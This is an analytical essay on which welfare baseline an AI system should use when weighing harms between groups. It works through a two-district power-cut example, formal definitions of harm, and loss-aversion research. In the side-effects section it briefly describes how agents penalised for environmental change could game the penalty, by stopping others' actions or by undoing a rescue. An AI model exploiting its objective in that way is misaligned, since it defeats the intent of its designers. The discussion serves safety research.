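# Whose Welfare Baseline Should an AI Use When Weighing Harms Across Populations?

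## What is a welfare baseline, and how can it change who counts as harmed?

A welfare baseline is the level of welfare with which people compare an outcome when they call it a harm or a benefit. Claims of harm depend on a baseline, though speakers seldom name it. Suppose a company cuts a machinist's pay from $30 an hour to $25. Most people would say that the company harmed her, because they compare her new wage with her old one. But if the firm would have closed without the cut and left her with no wage, the cut benefited her compared with what would otherwise have happened. Someone who worries only about hardship might say that she wasn't harmed, because $25 an hour is plenty to live on. All three views are compatible with the same facts about her, and they differ because they use different baselines.

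With one machinist, this is mostly a disagreement about a word. It becomes a practical problem when someone must decide which of two groups with different levels of welfare will bear a loss, because the choice of baseline can determine whose loss counts. AI systems have begun to take part in such decisions.

### Welfare and how to compare it

A person's welfare, or well-being, is how well their life goes for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists think welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants, a view economists adopted because choices reveal preferences, while pleasures can't be observed directly. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. These theories can disagree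 about people who want little. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood can choose to stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of life outside. He gets what he wants, but his life might have gone better elsewhere.

Welfarism is the view that outcomes should be ranked only by the welfare of individuals. For a welfarist, liberty matters because of how it affects people's lives. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) defend this view by arguing that a rule that prefers one outcome to another when nobody is better off in it will recommend empty gestures.

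To rank outcomes, a welfarist needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's welfare levels into a single ordering. One such rule adds up the levels, and another ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. Both require interpersonal comparisons, because the first involves weighing one person's gain against another's loss and the second involves identifying who is worst off. Blackorby and Bossert examine several well-known rules and find that if we know only how each person ranks the options for themselves, the only one of those rules that still works is dictatorship, where one individual's ordering becomes society's.

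A rule that adds up welfare doesn't need a baseline, because changing the fixed point from which each person's welfare is measured shifts the total by the same amount in every outcome. People who treat a harm as worse than a missed benefit do need one, because they have to know where harm begins. In *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, Patten finds this attitude behind the common view that the rich have a strict duty not to harm the world's poor but only a weak duty to benefit those they have not harmed.

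### The candidates

One option is an expectation baseline, which counts people as harmed when they end up worse off than they expected. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a "default utility" as the baseline and gives the example of a customer who leaves no tip. The customer harms an American waiter, who depends on tips and nearly always gets one, but not a waiter in a European country where tips aren't expected. The sums of money and the chain of cause and effect can be the same in both cases. An expectation baseline is attractive because people build their lives around what they expect. Its weakness is that people who have never had much may have learned to expect little.

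A second candidate is the status quo, on which someone suffers harm if they are worse off than before. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends a version of this against the standard objection, in which a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that slows the decline. The patient ends up worse off than before the drug, but it would be absurd to blame the doctor. Unruh replies that the patient does suffer harm, but that the doctor does not harm them. This distinction is also useful for AI systems, which will often act on people who were already badly off. Unruh finds another case harder to answer. A patient born with a painful condition has never been better off, so comparing their present with their past reveals no harm. Much the same is true of a district that has never had reliable electricity.

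Philosophers more often use a counterfactual baseline, which compares how people fare with how they would have fared without the action. This handles the doctor case well. It works less well when someone else would have caused the same injury. If Al breaks Tim's nose, but another person would have broken it had Al stayed at home, then Tim is no worse off than he would have been, so the broken nose doesn't count as a harm. The counterfactual baseline can also count too much as harm. Suppose Batman intends to give Robin a set of golf clubs, but tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, though few people would say that Batman harmed him.

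The last candidate is an absolute standard, the same level for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes a related idea, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "sufficiency view", which gives priority only to people below a certain threshold. An absolute standard counts the patient born in pain as harmed, but it misses losses among people who remain well off. Unruh's example is a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points. She has plainly lost something, but she is nowhere near badly off. Unruh therefore counts a person as harmed if their welfare is below a threshold *or* below a comparative baseline, which in Unruh's own version is the person's past welfare.

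These categories overlap in practice. The best-known attempt to apply them to whole populations, by Thomas Pogge, uses a counterfactual baseline that includes a moral standard. Pogge argues that rich countries harm the global poor by imposing unjust international rules. His baseline is how people would fare if the design of the global order were just, where justice requires at least that institutions fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. Patten objects that "just" could mean two things. It could mean fair rules of trade and finance. Patten imagines that 18 million people a year die of poverty under the actual rules and that 2 million would die under fair ones, which would make the rich responsible for 16 million deaths a year. But Patten does not believe the real gap is that large, because governments of poor countries can fail their own citizens even under fair rules. Alternatively,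 "just" could mean that nobody avoidably falls below a minimum. Ending harm would then end poverty by definition, but only because the duty not to harm, which sounds modest, would include the demanding duty to help. Patten seems right, at least, that the choice of baseline can largely determine a moral argument's conclusion even when nobody has defended that choice.

### A power shortage in two districts

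Suppose an AI system manages a city's electricity during a shortage and must cut 4 hours of power a day from one of two districts. District A gets 24 hours a day, and its residents expect all of them. District B gets 8, but after years of outages its residents count on only 4. The cut would take A from 24 hours to 20, or B from 8 to 4.

Take the cost of a cut to be the amount by which it deepens a district's shortfall below the baseline. If a district receives *h* hours and the baseline is *b*, the cost of losing four hours is

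max(0, *b* − (*h* − 4)) − max(0, *b* − *h*).

If the standard is 12 hours for everyone, for instance, B is 4 hours short before the cut and 8 hours short after it, so the cut adds 4 hours to B's shortfall.

| Baseline | Cost of cutting A | Cost of cutting B | Whom to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| What residents expect (A: 24, B: 4) | 4 hours | 0 hours | B |
| One standard for everyone (12) | 0 hours | 4 hours | A |
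| What each would otherwise have received (A: 24, B: 8) | 4 hours | 4 hours | Tie |

The same four hours of darkness fall on B, on A, or on whichever district loses the coin toss.

The status quo gives the same result as the third row here, because each district would have gone on receiving what it already had. The two can differ if a change was already under way. If engineers were about to finish a line that would bring B up to 12 hours, and the system sent them elsewhere, B would lose nothing compared with last week but four hours compared with what it would have received.

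The second row depends on where the standard is set. The World Bank grades electricity access in tiers that run from 4 hours a day at the bottom to 23 at the top. Against the 4-hour standard, neither cut counts as a loss, since B would land exactly on it. Our World in Data's *Definition* of access to electricity notes that this lowest tier covers a basic light and a phone charger. Against the 23-hour standard, cutting A counts as a loss of 3 hours and cutting B as a loss of 4, which is nearly the same. Any standard from 8 to 20 hours gives the result in the table. B also resembles real cases. ESMAP's *The Multi-Tier Framework for Energy Access*, which draws on 29 surveys in 27 countries, found a wide gap between having a connection and getting good service.

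Hours are also only a stand-in for welfare. The cut would take half of B's supply and a sixth of A's, and the fifth hour of electricity in a day probably does more for a household than the twenty-fourth. If so, A and B tie only in hours in the third row, and B loses more welfare. One could object that B's residents have arranged their lives around outages and would feel the loss less. Much of what follows is about whether that is true and, if so, whether it should matter.

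The philosopher Alastair Norcross would deny that any row gives the real harm. On his view, we can say that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another, but not simply that it harms them. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary notion of harm against this view. A planner who agreed with Norcross could still rank the two outcomes directly (20 and 8 hours against 24 and 4), but would need a rule for combining welfare.

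### Whose baseline?

Asking whose baseline to use can mean asking whose circumstances and expectations set the level, whether B's, A's, or those of a notional average citizen. It can also mean asking who has the authority to choose the level. These questions can have different answers. For example, a national regulator might decree that local expectations set the level everywhere, while B's residents, given a vote, might well insist on the 12-hour standard.

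Welfare economists leave the second question to a "social planner", a real or imaginary figure who represents society's preferences. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, explain that the planner chooses how much weight each person's utility gets, and that equal weights are also a choice. An engineer who trains a model to be right as often as possible has chosen equal weights, perhaps without noticing.

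Parties to a dispute will favour different baselines. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but overlooks one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the system's reading with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues can state this precisely as a disagreement about the default, or baseline, but they offer no general recipe for settling it, so somebody with authority has to decide.

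### Where AI systems face the choice

Allocation is the clearest case. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that machine learning in social settings always involves allocating something scarce, such as loans, jobs or places on a school's tutoring programme. Castillo (2026) reported in *Díaz-Canel Vows Fairer Power Outages with Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that in August 2026 Cuban officials were working with AI experts from the University of Havana to spread outages more fairly across the capital's municipalities. The officials gave no technical details, so it is unclear what "fairly" means there.

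Published methods do spell it out, and they differ. *Machine Learning for Campus Energy Resilience* (2025) describes a system that forecasts the shortfall and then divides it among groups of users by priority weights. Each unit of lost power counts the same for a given group however much that group has already lost, so the method uses no baseline. *Fairly Wired* (2025) points to work that aims to equalise households' connection time, which would mean cutting A's power. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to restore a grid after a disaster. The first minimises total cost. The second aims to serve an equal fraction of each area's demand. The third favours socially vulnerable areas but guarantees every area a set share of what it would have received under the second plan, so the second plan serves as a baseline.

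The choice of which district to cut can depend on how demand is estimated. If both districts want power around the clock, cutting A leaves A with 83% of its demand and B with 33%, while cutting B leaves A with 100% and B with 17%. Equalising the fractions then favours cutting A. But a planner might estimate B's demand as the 4 hours its residents have learned to count on. B would then appear fully served after the cut, and the system would cut B. An expectation baseline can thus enter through the demand data without anyone recognising it as a moral choice. It may be hard to find afterwards. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

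If a minister asks a chatbot whether a trade treaty harms poor farmers, the answer depends on whether the chatbot compares the treaty with the years before it, with no treaty, or with a fairer one. If the chatbot doesn't state which comparison it used, a minister who accepts the answer also accepts a baseline without being told what it is.

The effect of a baseline is least visible in refusals. Suppose a grid manager asks an AI assistant to draft a schedule that puts the whole cut on B, and the assistant's developer has told it to decline requests that would seriously harm other people. The assistant has no reason to decline if harm is measured against what B's residents expect, but under the 12-hour standard the schedule leaves a district that was already short of power even further below the minimum. And if the manager could easily write the schedule without help, the assistant's help harms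 nobody under a strict counterfactual test, for the same reason that Tim's broken nose didn't count as a harm.

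## How do formal definitions of harm for AI systems set the baseline?

An engineer who wants software to avoid harm has to define harm. Most attempts start from the counterfactual baseline, which philosophers have developed into the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, applies this account to overall harm and takes "what would have happened" to refer to the possible world without the event that is most like the actual world.

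Tim's broken nose is an example of preemption, where one bad event happens in place of another, and such cases are a problem for this account. In a harsher example, a coach flies into a rage at a philosopher named Phil and chokes him. If the coach hadn't been learning anger management, he would have dismembered Phil. Phil is therefore better off than he would have been, so the account seems to imply that the choking didn't harm him. Hanna defends the account by arguing that an act can harm someone in one respect without leaving them worse off overall. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, thinks the account uses the wrong baseline. A good baseline replaces the act with something neutral, and dismemberment isn't neutral, so Immerman would compare the choking with the coach doing nothing to Phil.

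In 2012, the philosopher Ben Bradley went further, calling the concept of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposing to replace it with better-behaved notions. That advice is harder for regulators to follow than for philosophers. Beckers and colleagues counted over 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for its AI Act.

One could also drop the comparison. On the view in Elizabeth Harman's *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009), you harm someone if you cause them pain, disability, death or some other state that is bad in itself, whatever would have happened otherwise. The coach then plainly harms Phil. But like an absolute standard, this view misses losses among people who remain well off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) suggests that this is because calling a state bad in itself apparently requires drawing a line somewhere on the scale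 of welfare. If that is right, non-comparative accounts contain an absolute standard.

### Baselines for side effects

AI researchers faced the same problem of choosing a baseline before they had a formal definition of harm. In the late 2010s, several groups tried to stop AI agents from doing damage while pursuing a goal by penalising changes to the agent's surroundings. To measure those changes, they had to choose a state of the world to compare against. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared three options in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018).

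If an agent is penalised for changes from the starting state, it can lower its penalty by preventing changes that other people make, such as a diner eating the food in front of them. If the baseline is instead a world where the agent never did anything, it could collect a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put the vase back without penalty, because it would have smashed anyway. Krakovna and colleagues favoured stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so putting the rescued vase back counts as damage. But each step starts from wherever the last one ended, so damage already done becomes part of the next baseline.

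These penalties measured changes in the environment, such as which states an agent could still reach, rather than anyone's welfare. The definitions that followed in 2022 dealt with welfare directly.

### A default action

Richens and colleagues start with three ingredients: a causal model, which is a set of equations for what would follow from each action; a utility function for the person affected; and a default action. To find out how much harm an action did, you first observe the outcome. You then use the model to work out what would have happened to the same person under the default action. If they would have done better, the difference in utility is the harm. If they would have done worse, the harm is zero. Where the model leaves several possibilities open, you average over them:

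harm = average of max(0, *u*(outcome under the default action) − *u*(actual outcome)).

Benefit is the mirror image. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility exceeds the default action's by exactly its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that simply maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make it more cautious, they have it maximise

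expected utility − κ × expected harm,

where κ measures aversion to harm. At κ = 1, an agent needs two units of benefit to justify one unit of harm. This resembles loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, except that κ applies only to losses relative to the default action.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the rule with an AI assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment. She expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment up to twentyfold, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An agent that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. An agent that penalises variance never chooses the $10 trade, however cautious it is, and may cancel the investment. The harm-averse agent, whose default action is to leave the investment alone, makes the $10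 trade once κ passes about 12, because the default lets it separate losses it causes from losses Alice would have suffered anyway.

The default action can depend on the agent's duties, so it isn't always inaction, and those duties have to be settled before harm can be measured. Suppose a patient dies untreated. If clinical guidelines told a doctor to treat the patient, Richens and colleagues take treatment as the default, and the doctor's failure to treat has a positive expected harm. If a passing stranger with no duty of care did nothing, they take doing nothing as the default, and the stranger harmed nobody.

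That could cause problems in the power shortage. If the city's operators have always cut District B, an engineer might enter that schedule as the default action. Cutting B again would then count as harmless, because an action can't turn out worse than itself, while cutting A would count as harm because it takes four hours of power from A. If the engineer entered "cut A" as the default instead, cutting A would count as harmless and cutting B as harm. Immerman's advice to compare with doing nothing is little help, since somebody has to go without power in a shortage.

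### A default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default *level of welfare*, written *d*, in place of a default action. Their formula is

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u*(alternative)) − *u*(actual)).

The alternative is an outcome that a different action would have brought about. If there are several, the one that gives the largest figure for harm counts. An action does harm only if it leaves someone below *d* and an alternative would have left them better off. Unruh counted a person as harmed if either kind of condition held, whereas Beckers and colleagues require both. Under their definition, Batman therefore didn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, as long as *d* is Robin's welfare without them.

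The definition uses "min" because *d* may be impossible to achieve. Suppose the customary tip on a $100 bill is $20, but a diner has only $5 and no way to get more. If she leaves all $5, she doesn't harm the waiter. If she leaves $1, the shortfall is $4, not $19.

With hours of electricity standing in for utility, two lines reproduce the verdicts in the power-shortage table:

- Cutting A: max(0, min(*d*, 24) − 20), which is 4 if *d* = 24 and 0 if *d* = 12.
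- Cutting B: max(0, min(*d*, 8) − 4), which is 0 if *d* = 4 and 4 if *d* = 8 or 12.

The three rows of the table correspond to three ways of setting *d*, and nothing else in the two lines changes.

The definition also uses a broader notion of cause to deal with preemption. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. Beckers and colleagues allow us to hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't actually kill him. If we do that and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

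### Two treatments with the same death rate

Both teams apply their definitions to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
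|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 20% | 20% |
| Patients harmed (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed (Beckers and colleagues) | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues take "no treatment" as the default action. Treatment 1 never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment would. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without treatment, so it harms 10% of patients relative to the default.

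Beckers and colleagues set *d* at the utility of a cure and compare each treatment with all the other options. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, because it kills before the disease can, so it harms 20% of patients. Patients who die after Treatment 1 die of the disease, so Treatment 1 harms them only if Treatment 2 would have saved them. That is true of 80% of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, or 16% of all patients.

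Treatment 1 does better on this definition, harming 16% of patients rather than 20%, only because of how the definition handles preemption. If the treatments' effects are independent, as both teams assume, one in five of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have died whatever the doctor chose. If you counted only the deaths that another choice would have prevented, Treatment 2 would also harm 16%.

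Beckers and colleagues object to using "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody. Someone who wanted only to minimise harm would leave every patient untreated rather than use Treatment 2, even though 50% would die instead of 20%. The rule that Richens and colleagues propose partly avoids this problem because it doesn't minimise harm alone. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1κ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the rule selects no treatment only when κ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues use much higher values, κ = 10 and κ = 100, in an illustration about drug doses, and they call a relatively large value appropriate for medicine.

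They reply that the default is only a point of comparison and that one can choose another. With Treatment 1 as the default, leaving patients untreated harms 30% of them, because half would die untreated and the treatment would have cured 60% of that half. They also object that Beckers and colleagues in effect compare each patient with whatever option would have been best for that patient, which a doctor usually can't know in advance. Drug trials compare a medicine with a control group, and researchers normally call a weaker medicine less effective, not harmful. Both replies seem fair, but an engineer can't determine from either one which default to enter.

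### The patient who got used to the medication

Another example shows how much can depend on *d*. A patient can take medication, which keeps them stable (utility 0.5), or have surgery, which restores full health (utility 1) but has a probability *p* of killing them (utility 0). Suppose *p* is 1%.

If the patient regards anything short of normal health as unacceptable, Beckers and colleagues set *d* at 1. Medication then does a harm of 0.5 in the 99% of cases where surgery would have worked, for an expected harm of 0.495. Surgery does harm only when it kills the patient, who would have had 0.5 on medication, so its expected harm is 0.005 and it is by far the less harmful choice. (*Quantifying Harm* gives these two figures as 0.5 and *p*, which don't follow from its formula but also favor surgery.)

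Now suppose the patient has taken the medication for some time and has got used to it. Beckers and colleagues think 0.5 is then a reasonable default. With that default, the expected harm of the medication drops to 0, that of surgery remains 0.005, and staying on the medication is the least harmful choice.

Beckers and colleagues present this as an advantage, because their approach can express the idea that you shouldn't risk a terrible outcome when you can be sure of one that is good enough. That may be sensible for a patient deciding about their own body. But the reversal happens without any change in the patient's health or the odds of surgery, and it doesn't depend on surgery being especially dangerous. With *d* at 0.5, a rule that only minimises harm favours the medication even if surgery kills one patient in a million, because improvements above *d* don't count.

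The same reasoning looks much worse when an official applies it to District B. Residents who have got used to four hours of power would have a default of four, and any plan to give them more would fail if it carried the slightest risk of giving them less. Philosophers say that people who have learned to want less because less was available have adaptive preferences. Whether these people really lose less is a separate question, which the formula can't be used to settle.

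### Many people with different defaults

For decisions that affect whole populations, Beckers and colleagues sketch what they call a collective utility model. Each person has their own utility function and their own default. The planner adds up everyone's expected harm, and may give small probabilities more or less weight than their size warrants, as people tend to do. The planner also lists in advance the groups that should not bear a disproportionate share of the harm. If a listed group's average harm exceeds the population average by more than a threshold β, the planner adds a penalty α to the total.

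The penalty addresses a worry about simply adding up harms. A policy that does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 seems much worse if all 1,000 are poor African Americans than if they were chosen at random, yet the total is the same in both cases.

However, the penalty applies only after the defaults have determined what counts as harm, so it can backfire. Suppose Districts A and B have equal populations, both are on the list, and β is one hour. If *d* is what residents expect, cutting B harms nobody and incurs no penalty. Cutting A does 4 hours of harm to each of its residents, against a city average of 2, which triggers the penalty. The penalty therefore protects the district with more power. If *d* is instead a common standard of 12 hours, the penalty protects B.

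Beckers and colleagues' own example of forced organ donation raises a similar difficulty. Five patients will die without transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by. Beckers and colleagues say that if the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. But the five patients are alive now. If their default is their present level of welfare, letting them die leaves them below it when an alternative would have saved them, so all five count as harmed under the formula. To get the intended result, *d* for each of them has to be death, because their illness will kill them without transplants. Hardly anyone thinks the hospital should kill Billy, but a low default for people who are already doomed is an odd explanation of why it shouldn't, and extending that explanation to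 populations whose prospects are merely poor would be dangerous.

Like the earlier definition, the model has no method for choosing the defaults, which Beckers and colleagues leave to future empirical and philosophical work.

### Is disagreement over the default a feature?

Both teams consider this openness a strength. In their earlier paper, Beckers and colleagues view possible disagreement about the default "as a feature of our definition". Richens and colleagues say much the same about the freedom to choose a comparison.

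Suppose a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle ahead, eight seconds from impact. The car's rules allow a driver ten seconds to take over, so it steers into a safety fence instead and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer says the alternative was a worse crash. Bob says the alternative was to alert him, since he could have swerved to safety. A formal model shows that they disagree about which actions were available, and knowing this would help a judge decide between them. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, likewise proposes to evaluate acts in light of a set of relevant alternatives.

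But the judge would still have to decide. Eggleston argues that tort law, among other things, needs a definite answer to whether a particular act harmed a particular person. An automated system needs one even sooner, because it can't act until somebody has given *d* a value. Choosing that value hides the disagreement and settles it in one party's favor, possibly without the other knowing there was anything to contest.

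A flexible default can also classify harmful acts as harmless. Richens and colleagues imagine that a thief takes money from Bob and that Bob's colleague, out of pity, gives him the same amount. If *d* is what Bob had at the start, he doesn't end up below it, so the theft did no harm. To count the theft as harm, one has to set *d* higher than anything Bob had reason to expect. By the same reasoning, a company's power cuts would be harmless if a charity made up for them with generators.

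Mathematical consistency doesn't settle the choice either. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three hypothetical options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 stay latent |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 cured with side effects, 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 cured without side effects, 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant disease |

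At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. These comparisons form a cycle, so whether weak antibiotics look acceptable depends on which option is already the standard of care. Sawant and Stensrud would avoid the cycle by comparing average utilities, which requires no such baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the individual comparisons but treats no option as the default. It compares pairs of actions and counts the people who would do worse under the action that is better on average.

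In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the counterfactual approach against the charge of incoherence. They prove that it satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice if preferences range over everything that would have happened under each option, not just what did happen. But coherence is a weak test. Koch and colleagues discuss a utility function that recommends a one-in-six chance of death over a one-in-seven chance in Russian roulette, which is absurd. They argue that the same function could be reasonable for a judge who gives more weight to avoiding needless coercion than to preventing crime, and who therefore releases a defendant without cash bail. The axioms permit both uses, so someone has to judge whether the function suits the situation.

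Beckers and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose differently between identical gambles depending on whether the setting was low-stakes or high-stakes, and suggest that the participants' default had shifted. That may well be how people think, but it doesn't follow that a planner should give poor districts a lower *d*.

Immerman's requirement of neutrality offers some guidance. If the baseline already includes a harm, a slightly smaller harm will look like a benefit. That counts against using the customary schedule as the default when the custom was unfair, and against setting *d* at expectations produced by years of unfair cuts. The requirement is partly circular, as Immerman admits, because recognising a neutral baseline requires already having some idea of what harm is. But it would stop grid operators from citing their past neglect of District B as a reason to cut its power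 again.

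## Should a loss below what people expect count for more?

District B's residents expect little power because of past neglect, while District A's expect it 24 hours a day only because they have always had it. Counting on this, District A's residents have bought freezers and taken jobs they can do from home, so losing four hours may well be worse for them than never having had those hours. Economists have a standard way to model this but disagree about whether a planner should use it.

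### From gambles to expectations

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles. The people they studied seemed to judge a gamble by its gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they already had, rather than by how rich it would leave them. They also gave losses more weight than equal gains. *Ranking Policies Under Loss Aversion and Inequality Aversion* (Kobus, Kurek and Parker, 2025) cites a 2020 project that broadly replicated the finding in 19 countries. Economists also found the pattern where no gambling was involved. In a 1990 experiment, the value people put on a coffee mug depended on whether the experimenters had told them they owned it.

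Prospect theory on its own is a poor guide to welfare, because it covers only changes. A millionaire who has just lost $100 would come out worse off than a beggar who has just found $5. In 2006 the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin put levels back in:

total utility = *u*(*c*) + η·μ(*u*(*c*) − *u*(*r*)).

Here *c* is what a person gets, *r* is the reference point, and *u* is ordinary utility. The function μ leaves gains unchanged and multiplies losses by λ, while η sets how much gains and losses matter compared with the level of utility. Kőszegi and Rabin also moved the reference point from what people have to what they expect. Someone who expected a $5,000 raise and gets $1,000 therefore suffers a loss, despite being richer than before.

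In the power shortage, if hours again stand in for utility, with η = 1 and λ = 2, cutting A takes its total from 24 to 20 − (2 × 4) = 12, a drop of 12. B starts at 8 + 4 = 12, because its residents get four hours more than they expect. A cut takes B to 4, a drop of 8. The formula favours cutting B, though less drastically than the pure expectation baseline, on which B lost nothing.

That verdict depends on B's residents expecting less than they get and on every hour being equally valuable. But Kőszegi and Rabin assumed that people's expectations are accurate. If B reliably gets 8 hours, accurate residents would expect 8, and cutting either district would cost 12. If instead each doubling of supply is worth the same, so that *u* is the logarithm of hours, cutting A costs 0.55 and cutting B costs 1.39, even if B's residents expect only 4 hours.

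With η = 1 and λ = 2, a unit of utility lost below the reference point counts (1 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 1.5 times as much as a unit lost above it. That ratio never exceeds λ, however large η is. So A's expectations can change the decision only if its hours are worth nearly as much to A as B's hours are to B.

### How much heavier is a loss?

Studies usually find that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates of this ratio, λ, from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Tversky and Kahneman had estimated 2.25 in 1992. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two smaller meta-analyses with lower figures, 1.31 for financial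 gambles and 1.49 to 1.73 for choices between brands.

These numbers can't be used directly as λ in Kőszegi and Rabin's formula. In prospect theory, utility consists only of gains and losses, so λ is the whole ratio between a loss and an equal gain. In the formula above, part of every loss already appears in *u*(*c*), so an overall ratio of 2 with η = 1 requires λ = 3. Cutting A would then lower utility by 16 and cutting B by 8. An engineer who copied "λ = 2" from the literature into this formula would understate loss aversion.

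Although people are loss averse on average, many individuals are not. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, ran three surveys of representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, with real money at stake. About half were "loss tolerant", meaning they would accept gambles that lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70–90% of participants were loss averse. Researchers also dispute whether small losses produce the effect at all. Zeif and Yechiam (2023), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, think they don't, while *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (2023) argues that some of the evidence for that view doesn't separate loss aversion from other features of how people handle risk.

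Variation between countries is a bigger problem for a planner who compares populations. Meissner, Gassmann and colleagues (2022), in *Individual characteristics associated with risk and time preferences*, analysed the choices of about 12,600 people in eight European countries. Respondents chose between coin flips, such as one that wins €15 or loses €20 and one that wins €150 or loses €100. The average loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.93. It was 1.98 in the UK and France, 1.97 in Sweden, 1.95 in Italy, 1.93 in Germany and 1.81 in Poland, but only 1.60 in Spain and Romania.

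Suppose an AI system counts gains at face value and multiplies each loss by the national λ. A €100 loss then counts as 198 in Britain and 160 in Romania. The British loss weighs 24% more, although the Romanian is probably poorer.

Using λ to weigh a Briton's loss against a Romanian's would be a misuse, because λ compares a person's losses with *the same person's* gains. A higher λ in Britain might mean that losses hurt Britons more or that gains please them less, and choices between coin flips can't show which. The planner needs a separate way to compare welfare between people.

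The differences between countries may not be due to nationality. Once Meissner and colleagues controlled for age, income and other traits, Spain and Romania no longer differed significantly from Germany. Using personal traits instead of nationality would hardly be better. Men's λ was 0.14 lower than women's, so the same loss would count for less if a man suffered it. Findings on age and income also conflict. Meissner and colleagues found that loss aversion falls with both, whereas *Individual level loss aversion riskless and risky choices*, a study of 660 customers of a car manufacturer, found that it rises with both.

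### A preference or a mistake?

Even with a reliable estimate of λ, the planner would still face the moral question of whether losses should count for more. People who go to great lengths to avoid losses may know what is good for them, or they may be making a mistake, like a homeowner who turns down a good offer because it is below what she paid.

Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, handle this by giving the planner's judgment a symbol, π. People in their model act as if they were maximising

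*u*(*x*) + *y* + *v*(*x*, *r*),

where *x* is the amount of some good, *y* is money for everything else, and *v* is the payoff from gaining or losing relative to *r*. The planner measures their welfare as

*u*(*x*) + *y* + π·*v*(*x*, *r*).

Setting π = 1 treats loss aversion as part of welfare, while π = 0 treats it as a bias that affects what people do but not how well their lives go.

Suppose a policy lowers the reference point. People who don't change their behaviour then have smaller losses, because they compare the same outcome with a lower standard. This direct effect counts only if π = 1. But people also change what they do. If π = 1, they were already choosing what was best for them, so a small change in behaviour makes almost no difference to their welfare. If π = 0, they had been consuming too much of the good to avoid a loss that didn't matter, so consuming less makes them better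 off.

In the simplest version of the model, both effects are positive or zero, so lowering the reference point never reduces a person's welfare, whatever the value of π. The planner can therefore know the direction of the effect without deciding whether loss aversion is a mistake.

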